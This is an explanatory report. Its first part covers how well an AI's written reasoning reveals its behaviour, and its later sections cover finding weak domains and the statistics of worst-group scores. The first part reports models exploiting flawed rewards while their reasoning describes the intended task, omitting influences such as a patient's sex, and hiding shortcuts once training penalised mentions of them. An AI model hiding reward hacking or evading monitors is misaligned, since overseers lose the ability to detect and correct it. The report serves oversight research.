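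As the number of loops increased, the clearest declines in how much the chain of thought revealed came from stress tests in logic, science and engineering. Health and safety used the same kind of hint but showed no consistent decline, which suggests the kind of hint isn't the whole explanation. For law, knowledge and preference, the number of loops made no substantial difference to how much the chain of thought revealed, although the final answers revealed significantly less as the loops increased.

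Wang and colleagues found no evidence that looped models are systematically less monitorable than ordinary models of similar size or depth. The models also differed in their training, so the comparison might not reveal a small effect.

The scores for individual subjects are also noisy, because the researchers ran each question only four times with the hint and four times without it. They kept any question where the model did better with the hint. If a hint has no effect and the model is right half the time, the hinted runs will score higher by luck 36% of the time. The comparison between loop depths used only questions that improved at all three depths, which would happen by luck only about 5% of the time.

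### Is reasoning informative when a model needs it?

The leading explanation for these differences is that a chain of thought is informative when the model can't do the task without writing it out. If the model could have answered immediately, its reasoning may be a justification for an answer it had already reached. Emmons and colleagues proposed this explanation in 2025, in work separate from the legibility ratings described earlier. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper endorsed by Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, among others, drew the same distinction and warned that monitorability may be fragile.

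Dhoot's *Where does hint following and concealment arise?* provides some direct support for this account. Dhoot reports that eleven models readily followed simple hints, even wrong ones, but when using a hint required real computation, they wrote that computation out.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, argue that a model may need its chain of thought to reach an answer but not to process the particular thing a monitor is looking for. Suppose a model diagnosing a patient must first convert the laboratory values into familiar units. It needs to write out the conversion, but the patient's age could still influence the diagnosis without appearing in the reasoning.

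They distinguish four levels:

| Level | What the model needs the chain of thought for | Monitoring results so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | Many failures |
| 1 | Reaching the answer | Failures |
| 2 | Processing the property that the monitor looks for | Failures |
| 3 | A long unbroken stretch of work on that property | Probably perfect or nearly perfect |

The entry for level 3 is partly a guess. Bürger and colleagues think Emmons and colleagues very likely tested this level, but the original experiments did not measure it. They expect reasoning to become monitorable once the stretch of work is long enough, but have not tested this themselves.

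To test level 1, Bürger and colleagues looked for answers that a model gave less than 1% of the time when it had to respond immediately. The chain of thought behind such an answer can't be a justification of an answer the model already had. They then removed one attribute from the input, such as the patient's sex, and measured how much less often the model gave that answer. To limit noise, they counted only effects of more than 8 percentage points.

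On a difficult medical diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers for which the model needed its reasoning, and another clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. These influences almost never appeared in the written reasoning. The 19% figure would result, for example, if a model got a diagnosis right 50% of the time with the patient's sex in the record and 40.5% of the time without it.

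These results refute the simple version of the account, in which a chain of thought is monitorable whenever the model needs it. Their importance for safety is less clear. A patient's sex is a legitimate reason to favour one diagnosis over another, and a model might omit it as unremarkable. The experiments used four open models from the Qwen 3 and Gemma 4 families on benign tasks, so they don't show that a model would omit a harmful motive as readily. They also rest on the assumption that an attribute with a clear effect on the answer is a key factor that the reasoning should mention.

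Like other intervention tests, this one can't identify which individual answers the attribute influenced, so it is of limited use to a monitor that has to judge one diagnosis at a time.

Even so, the pattern resembles Astra's results on questions that included a patient's opinion, where the opinion shifted the answers but the reasoning gave a different rationale, even when it was longer. OpenAI did not report whether Astra could have answered those questions without reasoning, so they could belong to level 0 or level 1. In both cases, where the written reasoning falls short seems to depend as much on what the monitor is looking for as on the subject. The same chain of thought might show exactly how a model converted the laboratory values but not why it preferred one diagnosis.

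### Models need to write less down

If a chain of thought is most informative when the model needs it, monitoring should get harder as models become able to reason more without writing it down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and others, November 2026) found that this ability was greater in models that were better at predicting text before any further training (those with lower perplexity), and that some changes in architecture also improved it.

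OpenAI also measured how well models can control what they write in their reasoning. This ability increased with reinforcement learning and with training on text from other models. OpenAI concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

This evidence tests the necessity account only indirectly. OpenAI measured what models can do without a chain of thought and how well they control one, and calls both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model that could answer immediately may still write out useful reasoning, and the medical results show that a model can need its reasoning and still omit an important influence from it. The study supports a forecast of the general trend better than a prediction for any one task.

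draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that better text prediction goes with more ability to work without written reasoning. The inference from there to worse monitoring has the same gap.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests unreleased models and tracks several properties that make them monitorable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several such properties are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

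The clearest figures are for mathematics. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. Both figures are estimates of how hard the problems are, not how long the models took.

These results don't show whether the ability has grown as much in law or medicine. AISI also had to stop the model from reasoning to measure the ability, and OpenAI has no current plans to offer Astra with reasoning turned off. But Astra often wrote very little in OpenAI's tests even when it was allowed to reason, so the ability probably matters in ordinary use too.

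AISI's tests also show that models can sometimes evade monitors. In an earlier report, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, AISI warned that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on.

### Shortcuts that the reasoning doesn't mention

A habit picked up in training can also influence a model's answer, and then the input contains no hint for the monitor to find. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and receives a reward for each attempt. It may learn to exploit a flaw in the reward instead of doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking.

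Yan and Hewitt trained three open models on rewards with deliberate flaws, and trained control models on correct ones. Both groups saw the same prompts. A second model then read the reasoning and judged whether the first was pursuing the stated task or something else. The table gives the range over the three models:

| Task | What the flawed reward favoured | Outputs with the hack | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|
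| Writing within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 100% | 0.08–0.31 |
| Judging two equally good responses | Preferring the one from Google's Gemini | 93–100% | 0.01–0.04 |
| Coding | Passing some tests but not all | 59–67% | 0.00–0.27 |

Flagging half of the outputs at random would score 0.25 on the first two tasks and slightly more on coding. Only one of the nine combinations of task and model beat that. The scores are low mainly because the monitor missed most of the hacks, flagging 18% of them on average. A monitor that never flags anything would also score zero, and inverting its judgements would make it flag everything, so a score near zero doesn't mean that the signal is reversed.

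Judging was clearly the worst of the three tasks. The coding scores varied too much between training runs for a firm comparison with the word-limit task; one model averaged 0.27 with a spread of 0.27.

On the word-limit task, the models wrote up to three times the permitted length while their reasoning was mainly about staying within the limit. The necessity account can explain this, since writing too much requires no planning. It can also explain the judging results, since a model can favour one developer's responses without working anything out. The behaviour could still do harm, because a biased judge could distort many decisions while its reasoning looked fair.

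Google found a related problem while preparing Gemini 4. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Over the course of training, terms associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, according to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Anyone who tracked only those terms would have concluded that the model was taking far fewer shortcuts.

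The model's solutions suggested the opposite. Features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A rough calculation shows how misleading the word count was. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, matching the 26% increase. The number it took silently would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it discussed would have fallen from 89 to 80. That is a drop of only 10%, while the word count fell by 61%. The two measures needn't match, because a model can mention a shortcut once or many times, and the features in the solutions are only a sign of hacking.

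Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty was computed without the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is evidence that pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. Both runs are weak evidence of how large the effect would be elsewhere, since the first was small and not part of any production model.

A monitorability score based on independent checks of the solutions would have shown the change. If a monitor detected every shortcut the model discussed but none of the others, and raised no false alarms, its g-mean² would have fallen from 0.89 to 0.64.

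## How can weak domains be found when nobody has labelled them?

Researchers can search automatically for groups of similar questions on which a model's confidence is consistently too high or too low. One method found large groups of this kind for open language models, although some of the evidence is weaker than the headline figures make it appear. The search needs many questions with known answers but no subject labels, and the groups it finds are hard to describe in words.

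### Hidden stratification in medical images

The problem first drew attention in medicine. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) gave the name "hidden stratification" to unlabelled subtypes of cases that can affect how well a classifier works.

One worrying example is a classifier that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Its overall AUC was 0.87. AUC here measures how well the classifier's scores separate patients with the condition from those without it, not right answers from wrong ones. A radiologist reviewed the errors and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors use to treat a collapsed lung. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

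The classifier had apparently learned to recognise the drain used to treat a pneumothorax. In the test set, 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected treated patients rather than untreated ones, whose condition is life-threatening.

A second classifier detected 98.1% of 643 hip fractures, but only 91.1% of the 81 that were of a type called cervical. About 7 of the roughly 12 fractures it missed were cervical, although that type made up only an eighth of the cases.

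Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried to find such subtypes automatically, by clustering X-rays according to the classifier's internal features. This worked well for pneumothorax, where only 17% of the X-rays in the high-error cluster showed a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. It failed for bone X-rays, where the clusters had nearly the same shares of the subtypes that the radiologist had identified.

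Researchers now call this kind of search slice discovery. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a model trained on both images and text to turn each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. It then clusters the embeddings, taking the classifier's errors into account, and looks for a phrase that describes each cluster. In tests on 1,235 cases with a known weak slice, Domino found the slice in only 36%, though this was 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

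Most slice discovery methods look for errors, so they can miss slices where the model's confidence is misleading. Suppose a model gets 60% of the questions right in each of two slices, but its stated confidence is 60% in one and 95% in the other. A search for errors would treat the two slices alike, even though the model's confidence is misleading only in the second.

### Mapping miscalibration

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar search for misleading confidence directly. Let $f(X)$ be the model's confidence on an input $X$, and let $Y$ be 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. They define the miscalibration field as

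$$\delta(x) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y - f(X) \mid X = x\,]$$

This is the model's true chance of being right on input $x$ minus its confidence. A negative value means overconfidence and a positive value means underconfidence.

A single answer is either right or wrong, so it reveals little about the field. In the earlier example, a model reports 80% confidence on every question about geography and tax law. Each right answer leaves a residual, $Y - f(X)$, of +0.2, and each wrong answer leaves −0.8. The residuals average +0.15 in geography, where the model is right 95% of the time, and −0.15 in tax law, where it is right 65% of the time. In an equal mix, they average zero. The method therefore has to group related questions without the subject labels.

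It starts from the language model's internal state at the end of each question. A small neural network, $\phi$, converts that state into a position in a new space. The method then estimates the field at each question by averaging the residuals $r_i$ of other questions, with more weight on closer ones:

$$\hat\delta_\phi(x) = \frac{\sum_i K(\phi(x),\phi(x_i))\, r_i}{\sum_i K(\phi(x),\phi(x_i))}$$

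The weight $K$ is 1 for two questions in the same position and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Training adjusts $\phi$ to make the following loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \hat\delta_\phi(x_i)^2 + \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \bigl[\max(0,\; m_{\min} - m_i)\bigr]^2$$

The first term grows as local averages move away from zero. It is 0 if $\phi$ mixes geography with tax law, because their averages cancel, and 0.15² = 0.0225 if $\phi$ separates them.

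However, the reward would be much larger if $\phi$ placed every question on its own. The average squared residual would then be 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16, but $\phi$ would have learned only which answers happened to be right. The second term prevents this by adding a penalty whenever $m_i$, the total weight of the questions around question $i$, falls below 20. $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts.

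Training uses batches of 1,024 questions, so the minimum corresponds to about 2% of the data. The method is therefore likely to mix a much smaller weak domain with the questions around it.

In the earlier simulation with three clusters, the estimated field had a correlation of 0.95 with the true one. The method also recovered a field that alternated smoothly between bands of overconfidence and underconfidence, and did worse mainly when the errors were small and the bands narrow. A neural network trained to predict each residual directly failed on the narrowest bands. Finding the right neighbours is much harder in practice, because a language model's internal state contains thousands of numbers, while the simulated inputs had only two coordinates.

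### Results for twelve language models

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar applied the method to 12 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, using four datasets. Three contain multiple-choice questions: MMLU, its harder successor MMLU-Pro, and the medical test MedMCQA. In the fourth, HH-RLHF, the model predicts which of two chatbot responses a person preferred.

For each pairing of a model with a dataset, they marked the test questions where the estimated field was below −0.05 or above +0.05. They then compared the worse of these two slices with the whole test set, using a smoothed version of ECE. The gap was at least 0.06 in 18 of the 48 pairs:

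| Dataset | Models with a gap of at least 0.06 | Largest gap | Share of test questions in those models' worst slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 7 of 12 | 0.132 (Qwen3-8B) | 11–48% |
| MMLU | 6 of 12 | 0.124 (Llama 3.2 3B) | 5–41% |
| MedMCQA | 3 of 12 | 0.084 (Llama 3.2 1B) | 39–42% |
| MMLU-Pro | 2 of 12 | 0.110 (Gemma 3 1B) | 0.7–35% |

According to the paper, the worst slice held 41% of the test questions on average in these 18 pairs. But the sizes it lists for the individual pairs average only about 26%, and it doesn't explain the difference. Even 26% is far too large a share to dismiss as a few odd questions. The exception is Gemma 3 1B on MMLU-Pro, whose worst slice contains only about 8 questions, too few to support its large gap.

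In several model families, the field varied more across questions in larger models. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest that larger models may improve unevenly, so their confidence becomes reliable in some areas but not others. The gaps changed less regularly with model size. On HH-RLHF, they rose steadily for Qwen3, from 0.083 to 0.132. For Llama, the gap was 0.011 at 1 billion parameters, 0.106 at 3 billion and 0.002 at 8 billion.

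### How much of this is hidden structure?

The pooled ECE is never higher than the weighted average of the ECEs of the parts, so some gap is expected whenever a method divides up the data. The size of the gap is more informative than the fact that one exists.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how large a gap could arise without a real pattern by shuffling the training and validation labels for six of the pairs and rerunning the method 20 times on each. The real gap was larger in all six, but for Qwen3-8B on HH-RLHF the shuffled runs still gave an average gap of 0.063, above the 0.06 cut-off. Seven of the 18 pairs have gaps below 0.07, and only one of those was checked this way, so the count of 18 may be too high.

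A gap can also come from miscalibration that an ordinary calibration plot would show. Suppose a model reports 60% confidence on half of the questions and gets 60% of them right, but reports 95% on the other half and gets 80% right. Its ECE is 0.075 overall and 0.15 on the high-confidence half, so there is a gap of 0.075 without any hidden region. Corrections based only on confidence should fix this problem, but they worked less consistently in the discovered regions than corrections based on the field, which suggests that at least some of the structure is hidden.

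Results on HH-RLHF need careful interpretation because the confidence score is the model's probability that the person preferred the first response. A negative field means the model favours the first response too strongly, so a model that exaggerates all its preferences would produce negative regions where it prefers the first response and positive regions where it prefers the second.

The maps were fairly stable when the researchers repeated the training from different random starting points. The estimated fields had correlations of 0.81 to 0.98 between runs and agreed on the direction of the error for 79–91% of the questions. Training $\phi$ increased the share of pairs in which the method found a positive gap to 80%, from 58% when it used the language model's internal states directly.

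The study covers only base models, which have not had the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar chose them because their confidence varies more. It is unclear how well the method would work on chatbots that report 90–100% confidence on nearly everything. The method also requires answers that are either right or wrong, and access to the model's internal state, which outside users of commercial models usually don't have.

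The field measures calibration rather than discrimination, so it can miss a domain where confidence matches accuracy but doesn't indicate which answers are wrong, as with the imaginary Model A.

*FALCON-Discover* (Cenacchi, Cao and Yang, 2026) looks for compact groups of confident errors. The method combines a prediction's confidence with evidence from similar examples and a test of whether the prediction stays the same when the input changes slightly. Ranking predictions by confidence alone found few of the dangerous errors.

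### Naming and confirming a slice

To tell users where not to trust a model, someone has to describe those cases in words, which is harder than it sounds. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, showed 15 computer science students groups of photos on which an object detector had done badly, and asked them to describe the kind of photo it failed on. The researchers then tested the detector on other photos that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the detector's accuracy on those photos was at least 20 percentage points below its usual accuracy for that type of object.

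| How the researchers chose the photos | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot, another slice discovery method | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Three students saw each slice, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot.

Descriptions that fitted most of the photos were no more likely to be correct than descriptions overall. Of those that matched at least 15 of the 20 photos shown, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of slices from the two methods. Johnson and colleagues suggest this happens because the methods select errors. For example, a slice might consist mainly of giraffes behind trees that the detector missed, even though the detector finds most other giraffes behind trees.

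The miscalibration maps have the same difficulty. On MMLU-Pro, the regions Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found for Qwen3-8B mixed subjects, so no single subject label would describe them.

A search through many slices will turn up some that look bad by chance, so a proposed description needs testing on questions not used to find it. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) introduces a procedure for this called JANUS. It starts with a fixed list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is long. It keeps a property if error rates differ more between questions with and without it than they usually do when the property is shuffled across questions. It then requires a difference of at least 10 percentage points in the same direction on separate questions.

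In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to find codes in linked tables, and JANUS confirmed that the model made more errors when the search took more steps (65% against 7.5%). JANUS confirmed no pattern on samples from two public benchmarks, but those samples contained only 115 and 150 questions. In simulations of that size, it confirmed a true 10-point difference less than 4% of the time, and it needed a difference of about 36 to 47 points to confirm a pattern 80% of the time. If a small test doesn't confirm that a slice is weak, that is therefore very weak evidence that the slice is sound.

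### What other ways of searching miss

An operator could instead sort questions by recorded information, cluster them by meaning or ask experts where a model is likely to fail. Each approach has different blind spots:

| Approach | What it needs | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting by metadata | Recorded attributes, such as subject or language | Causes that nobody recorded, and differences within a label |
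| Clustering by meaning | An embedding of each question | Failures that cut across topics, or different failures within one topic |
| Asking experts for subtypes | Expert time to define and label them | Subtypes that the experts don't think of, or that appear later |
| Having experts review errors | Expert time and a collection of errors | Rare subtypes, and patterns that people don't notice |
| Learning a miscalibration field | Confidence scores, internal states and many marked answers | Small regions, and confidence that is right on average but uninformative |

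Metadata works well when it records the cause of the failure. In *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026), searches that used metadata did well at finding X-rays taken from an angle that was rare in the training data, because hospitals record the angle. When the weak slice came from wrong labels, more than half of the repeated searches using metadata alone found no valid slice. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) warns that clinically important failures don't always match the information developers have.

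For language models, the usual metadata is a subject label, which can be too broad. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, cite a mathematics test on which a model scored 54% overall but from 27% to 74% on individual topics. Their method breaks the test down further, using concepts that a second network extracted from a language model's internal activity. It can find weaknesses only in concepts that this network learned to represent.

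Clustering by meaning can produce finer groups than subject labels. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to describe the skill each question tests, then clusters the descriptions into a tree. On one mathematics benchmark, GPT-4o mini scored 75.1% on counting combinations and arrangements but 49.1% on geometry problems that require trigonometry. Each branch comes with a description, which the miscalibration field lacks. EvalTree is designed to find low accuracy, but an operator could instead calculate the gap between confidence and accuracy on each branch.

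The weakness of this approach is that a model can get questions on the same topic wrong for different reasons. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a description of the model's mistake to each question before clustering. It also writes new questions in areas where the model has already failed. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it found 11 clusters of failures, compared with 2 from existing benchmarks. Because it searches for failures, its error rates don't indicate how often ordinary users would encounter them.

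*FailureScope* (2026) groups tasks mainly by which models fail on them rather than by topic. This can connect failures on unrelated topics, but one of its groups contained 278 tasks that did not separate cleanly.

Embeddings can also lack the information needed to find a weak domain. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that image classifiers learn to ignore irrelevant variations between images. If one of those variations causes errors, a search through the classifier's own embeddings may miss it.

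Experts can supply knowledge that the metadata and embeddings lack, but their time is expensive. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of labels needed by having an algorithm choose which examples a person should label. With 250 labels of a possible 12,504, one version identified whether online comments belonged to a slice called "disagree" with 85.8% accuracy. Slices defined by a group of people, such as women or Christians, were easier to learn than those defined by readers' reactions. People had already defined all of these slices, so the experiment measured how few labels the method needs to recover a known category and did not test whether it can discover a new one.

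## What do worst-group scores and stratified reports add, and how far can they be trusted?

A worst-group score is the score for the domain or slice where the model does worst. It can reveal a failure that an average hides, but it is unreliable when domains contain few errors. Even if a model does equally well in six domains, one of them will usually look weak by chance. A stratified report gives the score, item count and uncertainty for each domain, so readers can judge whether a low score is more than noise. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra contains several breakdowns by domain, but not always with the counts readers need.

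### Scores for the worst domains

In the earlier example of a monitor that scored 0.9 in nine test environments and 0.1 in a tenth, the worst-group score is 0.1. Adding 30 more environments where the monitor scores well raises the average but leaves the worst-group score unchanged.

The worst-group score ignores every other domain, so a monitor that scored 0.1 in all ten environments would get the same result. A compromise is the mean of the worst tail, which financial analysts call conditional value at risk, or CVaR. If $s_{(1)} \le s_{(2)} \le \dots \le s_{(K)}$ are the scores of $K$ domains in order, the mean of the worst $k$ is

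$$\mathrm{CVaR} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} s_{(j)}$$

The average score of the $k$ lowest-scoring groups out of $K$ equals the worst-group score when $k = 1$ and the ordinary average when $k = K$. For the worst two of the ten environments, it is (0.1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.5. The choice of $k$ is arbitrary and can matter a lot. For example, the worst four of the 40 environments average 0.7. An operator can also define the low-scoring tail by expected use, such as the worst 10% of the questions users ask. Some training methods target the same average.

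For calibration, the equivalent of a worst-group score is MaxECE, the highest ECE in any group. Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, report it alongside a measure of multicalibration, which means calibration within every one of a chosen, possibly overlapping, collection of groups. For each group $g$ and confidence bin $b$, they compute

$$m_{g,b} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \,\in\, g,\, b} (Y_i - f_i)$$

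Here $f_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$, $Y_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $n$ counts all the answers in the test, not just those in the group. If $\mu_g$ is the group's share of the answers, the two measures are

$$\mathrm{MC} = \max_{g,b}\,|m_{g,b}| \qquad\qquad \mathrm{MaxECE} = \max_{g}\,\frac{1}{\mu_g}\sum_b |m_{g,b}|$$

Unlike MaxECE, MC does not divide by the group's share, so it can stay low when a small group is badly calibrated. The table compares two groups in a test of 1,000 answers. The model reports 90% confidence on every answer in both groups.

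| | Small group | Large group |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 50 | 500 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 86% |
| Contribution to MC | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| ECE within the group | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Gap in standard errors | 9.4 | 3.0 |

The groups contribute equally to MC, although confidence is far more misleading in the small one. If the small group's answers were spread evenly over five bins with the same gap, its contribution to MC would drop to 0.004, while its ECE would still be 0.40. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) points out that a group's unnormalised error can never exceed its share of the data. Any group with less than 2% of the answers therefore automatically meets a requirement to keep MC below 0.02.

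MC is still useful for measuring total harm. Each group in the table has 20 more errors than the model's confidence implies, so a company that pays for every error might care about both groups equally. A person whose questions all fall in the small group would care more about MaxECE. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) reports both kinds of measure for this reason, using a smoothed ECE for the worst group.

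Another option is to divide each gap by its expected sampling error, as in the last row of the table. *MCGrad* (2025) describes such a measure as showing the strongest statistical evidence of miscalibration in any group, and *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers. The measure guards against false alarms from tiny groups. But if the test is big enough, even a gap of one percentage point can be many standard errors wide, so a report also needs the size of the gap.

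### Few errors make a domain's score uncertain

For AUROC, a formula by Hanley and McNeil estimates the uncertainty from the number of correct answers $n_1$, the number of errors $n_0$ and the true AUROC $A$:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_0-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_1 n_0}}$$

$$Q_1 = \frac{A}{2-A} \qquad\qquad Q_2 = \frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

$Q_1$ is the chance that two randomly chosen correct answers both have higher confidence than a randomly chosen error. $Q_2$ is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than each of two randomly chosen errors.

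Medical researchers use the formula to check whether a study is large enough. *The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices*, for example, applied it to a blood test that was expected to separate about 41 patients from 152 others with an AUROC of 0.75. The standard error was 0.047, which the researchers considered precise enough.

In a domain with 230 correct answers, 20 errors and a true AUROC of 0.70, the AUROC estimate has a standard error of 0.053. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.60 to 0.80, a width of 0.21. In Cacioli's atlas, where the median score also rests on 20 errors, the median interval width is similar, at 0.202, and more than a third of the intervals are wider than 0.25.

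The formula is approximate because it assumes that confidence scores follow a particular distribution. Swapping the roles of correct answers and errors raises the standard error in the example from 0.053 to 0.067. The formula also ignores ties, which are common when models report only a few round values. DeLong's method uses the actual scores instead of making these assumptions. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compares the two methods on 40 sets of results from a drug-discovery program and finds close agreement. The biggest differences came from sets with only 8 and 16 positive cases, where DeLong's method may be less reliable than the formula.

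The uncertainty depends mostly on the rarer kind of answer, which for a good model is the errors. This table applies the formula to a domain of 250 questions with a true AUROC of 0.70:

| Accuracy | Errors | Standard error | Width of 95% interval | Questions needed for 20 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50 | 0.038 | 0.15 | 100 |
| 92% | 20 | 0.053 | 0.21 | 250 |
| 98% | 5 | 0.101 | 0.39 | 1,000 |

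Improving a model from 92% to 98% accuracy nearly doubles the uncertainty about whether its confidence is useful. Extra correct answers barely reduce that uncertainty. Raising their number to 2,300 while errors stay at 20 lowers the standard error from 0.053 to 0.050.

### The lowest score is usually too low

Suppose a model's true AUROC is 0.70 in all six domains, each with 230 correct answers and 20 wrong ones. Because of sampling noise, the lowest of the six measured scores will be about 0.63 on average. Across 198 such scores, one for each combination of model and subject group in the atlas, the lowest will be about 0.55, which a reader could easily mistake for a domain where confidence is almost useless. Both figures assume that the noise is independent and normally distributed. The lowest score could be lower still, because some combinations contain far fewer than 20 wrong answers.

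This bias can also reverse a comparison between models. If two models both have a true AUROC of 0.70 in every domain, but one makes 50 errors per domain and the other makes 5, their worst-group scores will average about 0.65 and 0.57, respectively. The more accurate model seems to have a weaker domain only because it makes fewer mistakes.

The bias mostly disappears when one domain really is much worse than the rest. If five domains are at 0.70 and the sixth is at 0.50, the sixth will nearly always come last, so the worst-group score will average close to 0.50. A worst-group score is therefore better at measuring a severe failure than at showing that no failure exists.

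MaxECE is too high for the same reason. Suppose a model reports 80% confidence on 25 answers in each of six domains and is perfectly calibrated in all of them. A typical domain will have an ECE of about 0.06 by chance, and the worst of the six will average 0.13. With 250 answers per domain, the worst will average 0.04. MC is less affected, because dividing by the size of the whole test shrinks a small group's noise as well as its real error.

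Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found an upward bias in all the common ways of summarising differences between groups. These include the gap between the best and worst group, the largest distance from the average, and the variance. For the variance, the bias has a simple form. If $\sigma_k$ is the standard error of group $k$'s score, then

$$\text{expected measured variance} = \text{true variance} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \sigma_k^2$$

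In the example with six equal domains, the true variance between domains is zero, but the measured scores will have a standard deviation of about 0.053. Subtracting the average squared standard error from the observed variance corrects for this.

Lum and colleagues warn that bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, can make the problem worse. Each resample adds more noise, so intervals for the difference between groups can miss the true value much more often than they should. They derived an estimator that subtracts both this added noise and the noise in the original sample. On a standard dataset of personal incomes, the usual methods found significant differences between groups, but these were no longer significant after the correction.

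Some scores shift with sample size, and *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (2025) shows that this can exaggerate or hide a gap between a large group and a small one.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to collect more questions, but a model that is right 98% of the time needs 1,000 questions per domain to produce 20 errors. If the questions are hard enough that the model gets only 80% right, 100 are enough. However, the result then describes hard questions, and the model's confidence may track its accuracy differently on the easy ones that users mostly ask. Choosing questions because one particular model failed them also makes the test unfair to that model.

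Requiring a minimum number of errors prevents the worst misreadings, but it removes the most accurate models. When Cacioli dropped combinations with fewer than ten errors, 170 of the 198 remained, but only 18 of the 33 models still had all six subject groups. Requiring an interval no wider than 0.25 left ten models with all six groups. It also lowered the average AUROC in formal reasoning from 0.655 to 0.586, partly because the remaining results came from less accurate models. Lum and colleagues point out that, in tests of people, leaving out small groups can further marginalise those already marginalised.

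Requiring a minimum number of errors is safer than limiting interval width. Gemini 2.5 Pro's natural science result would fail the error requirement because it has only 7 errors, but its misleadingly narrow interval would pass the width limit. The Hanley–McNeil formula gives an interval from about 0.26 to 0.71, which may be too wide because of ties but better warns readers that the result is uncertain.

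Every domain score needs a confidence interval. For proportions such as accuracy or a lie rate, the Wilson interval works better than the textbook formula when the group is small or the rate is near 0% or 100%. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), which tests how language models give advice, reports that DeepSeek-V3 failed in 8 of 35 cases of one type. That is 22.9%, with a Wilson interval from 12.1% to 39.0%. The paper advises readers to treat rates from its smallest groups as a rough ranking rather than as precise values.

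For AUROC, a random resample may contain no errors, which leaves the score undefined. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for analysing subgroups, avoids this by resampling correct and incorrect cases separately when there are few of them. But no interval fully makes up for a tiny sample. In simulations of medical subgroups, *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) found that the chance of detecting a real difference fell sharply as the groups became narrower, and that the standard intervals missed the true value too often.

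Testing many domains produces false alarms. If none of 198 combinations is unusual, a test at the 5% level will still flag about ten. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses it when comparing each group of patients with all the others. The correction also makes real failures harder to confirm. Suppose a domain has no signal, with a true AUROC of 0.50, and an evaluator uses 230 correct answers and 20 errors to test whether it falls below 0.70. The test detects the shortfall about 92% of the time without correction, 81% after correction for six domains, and 53% after correction for 198 combinations.

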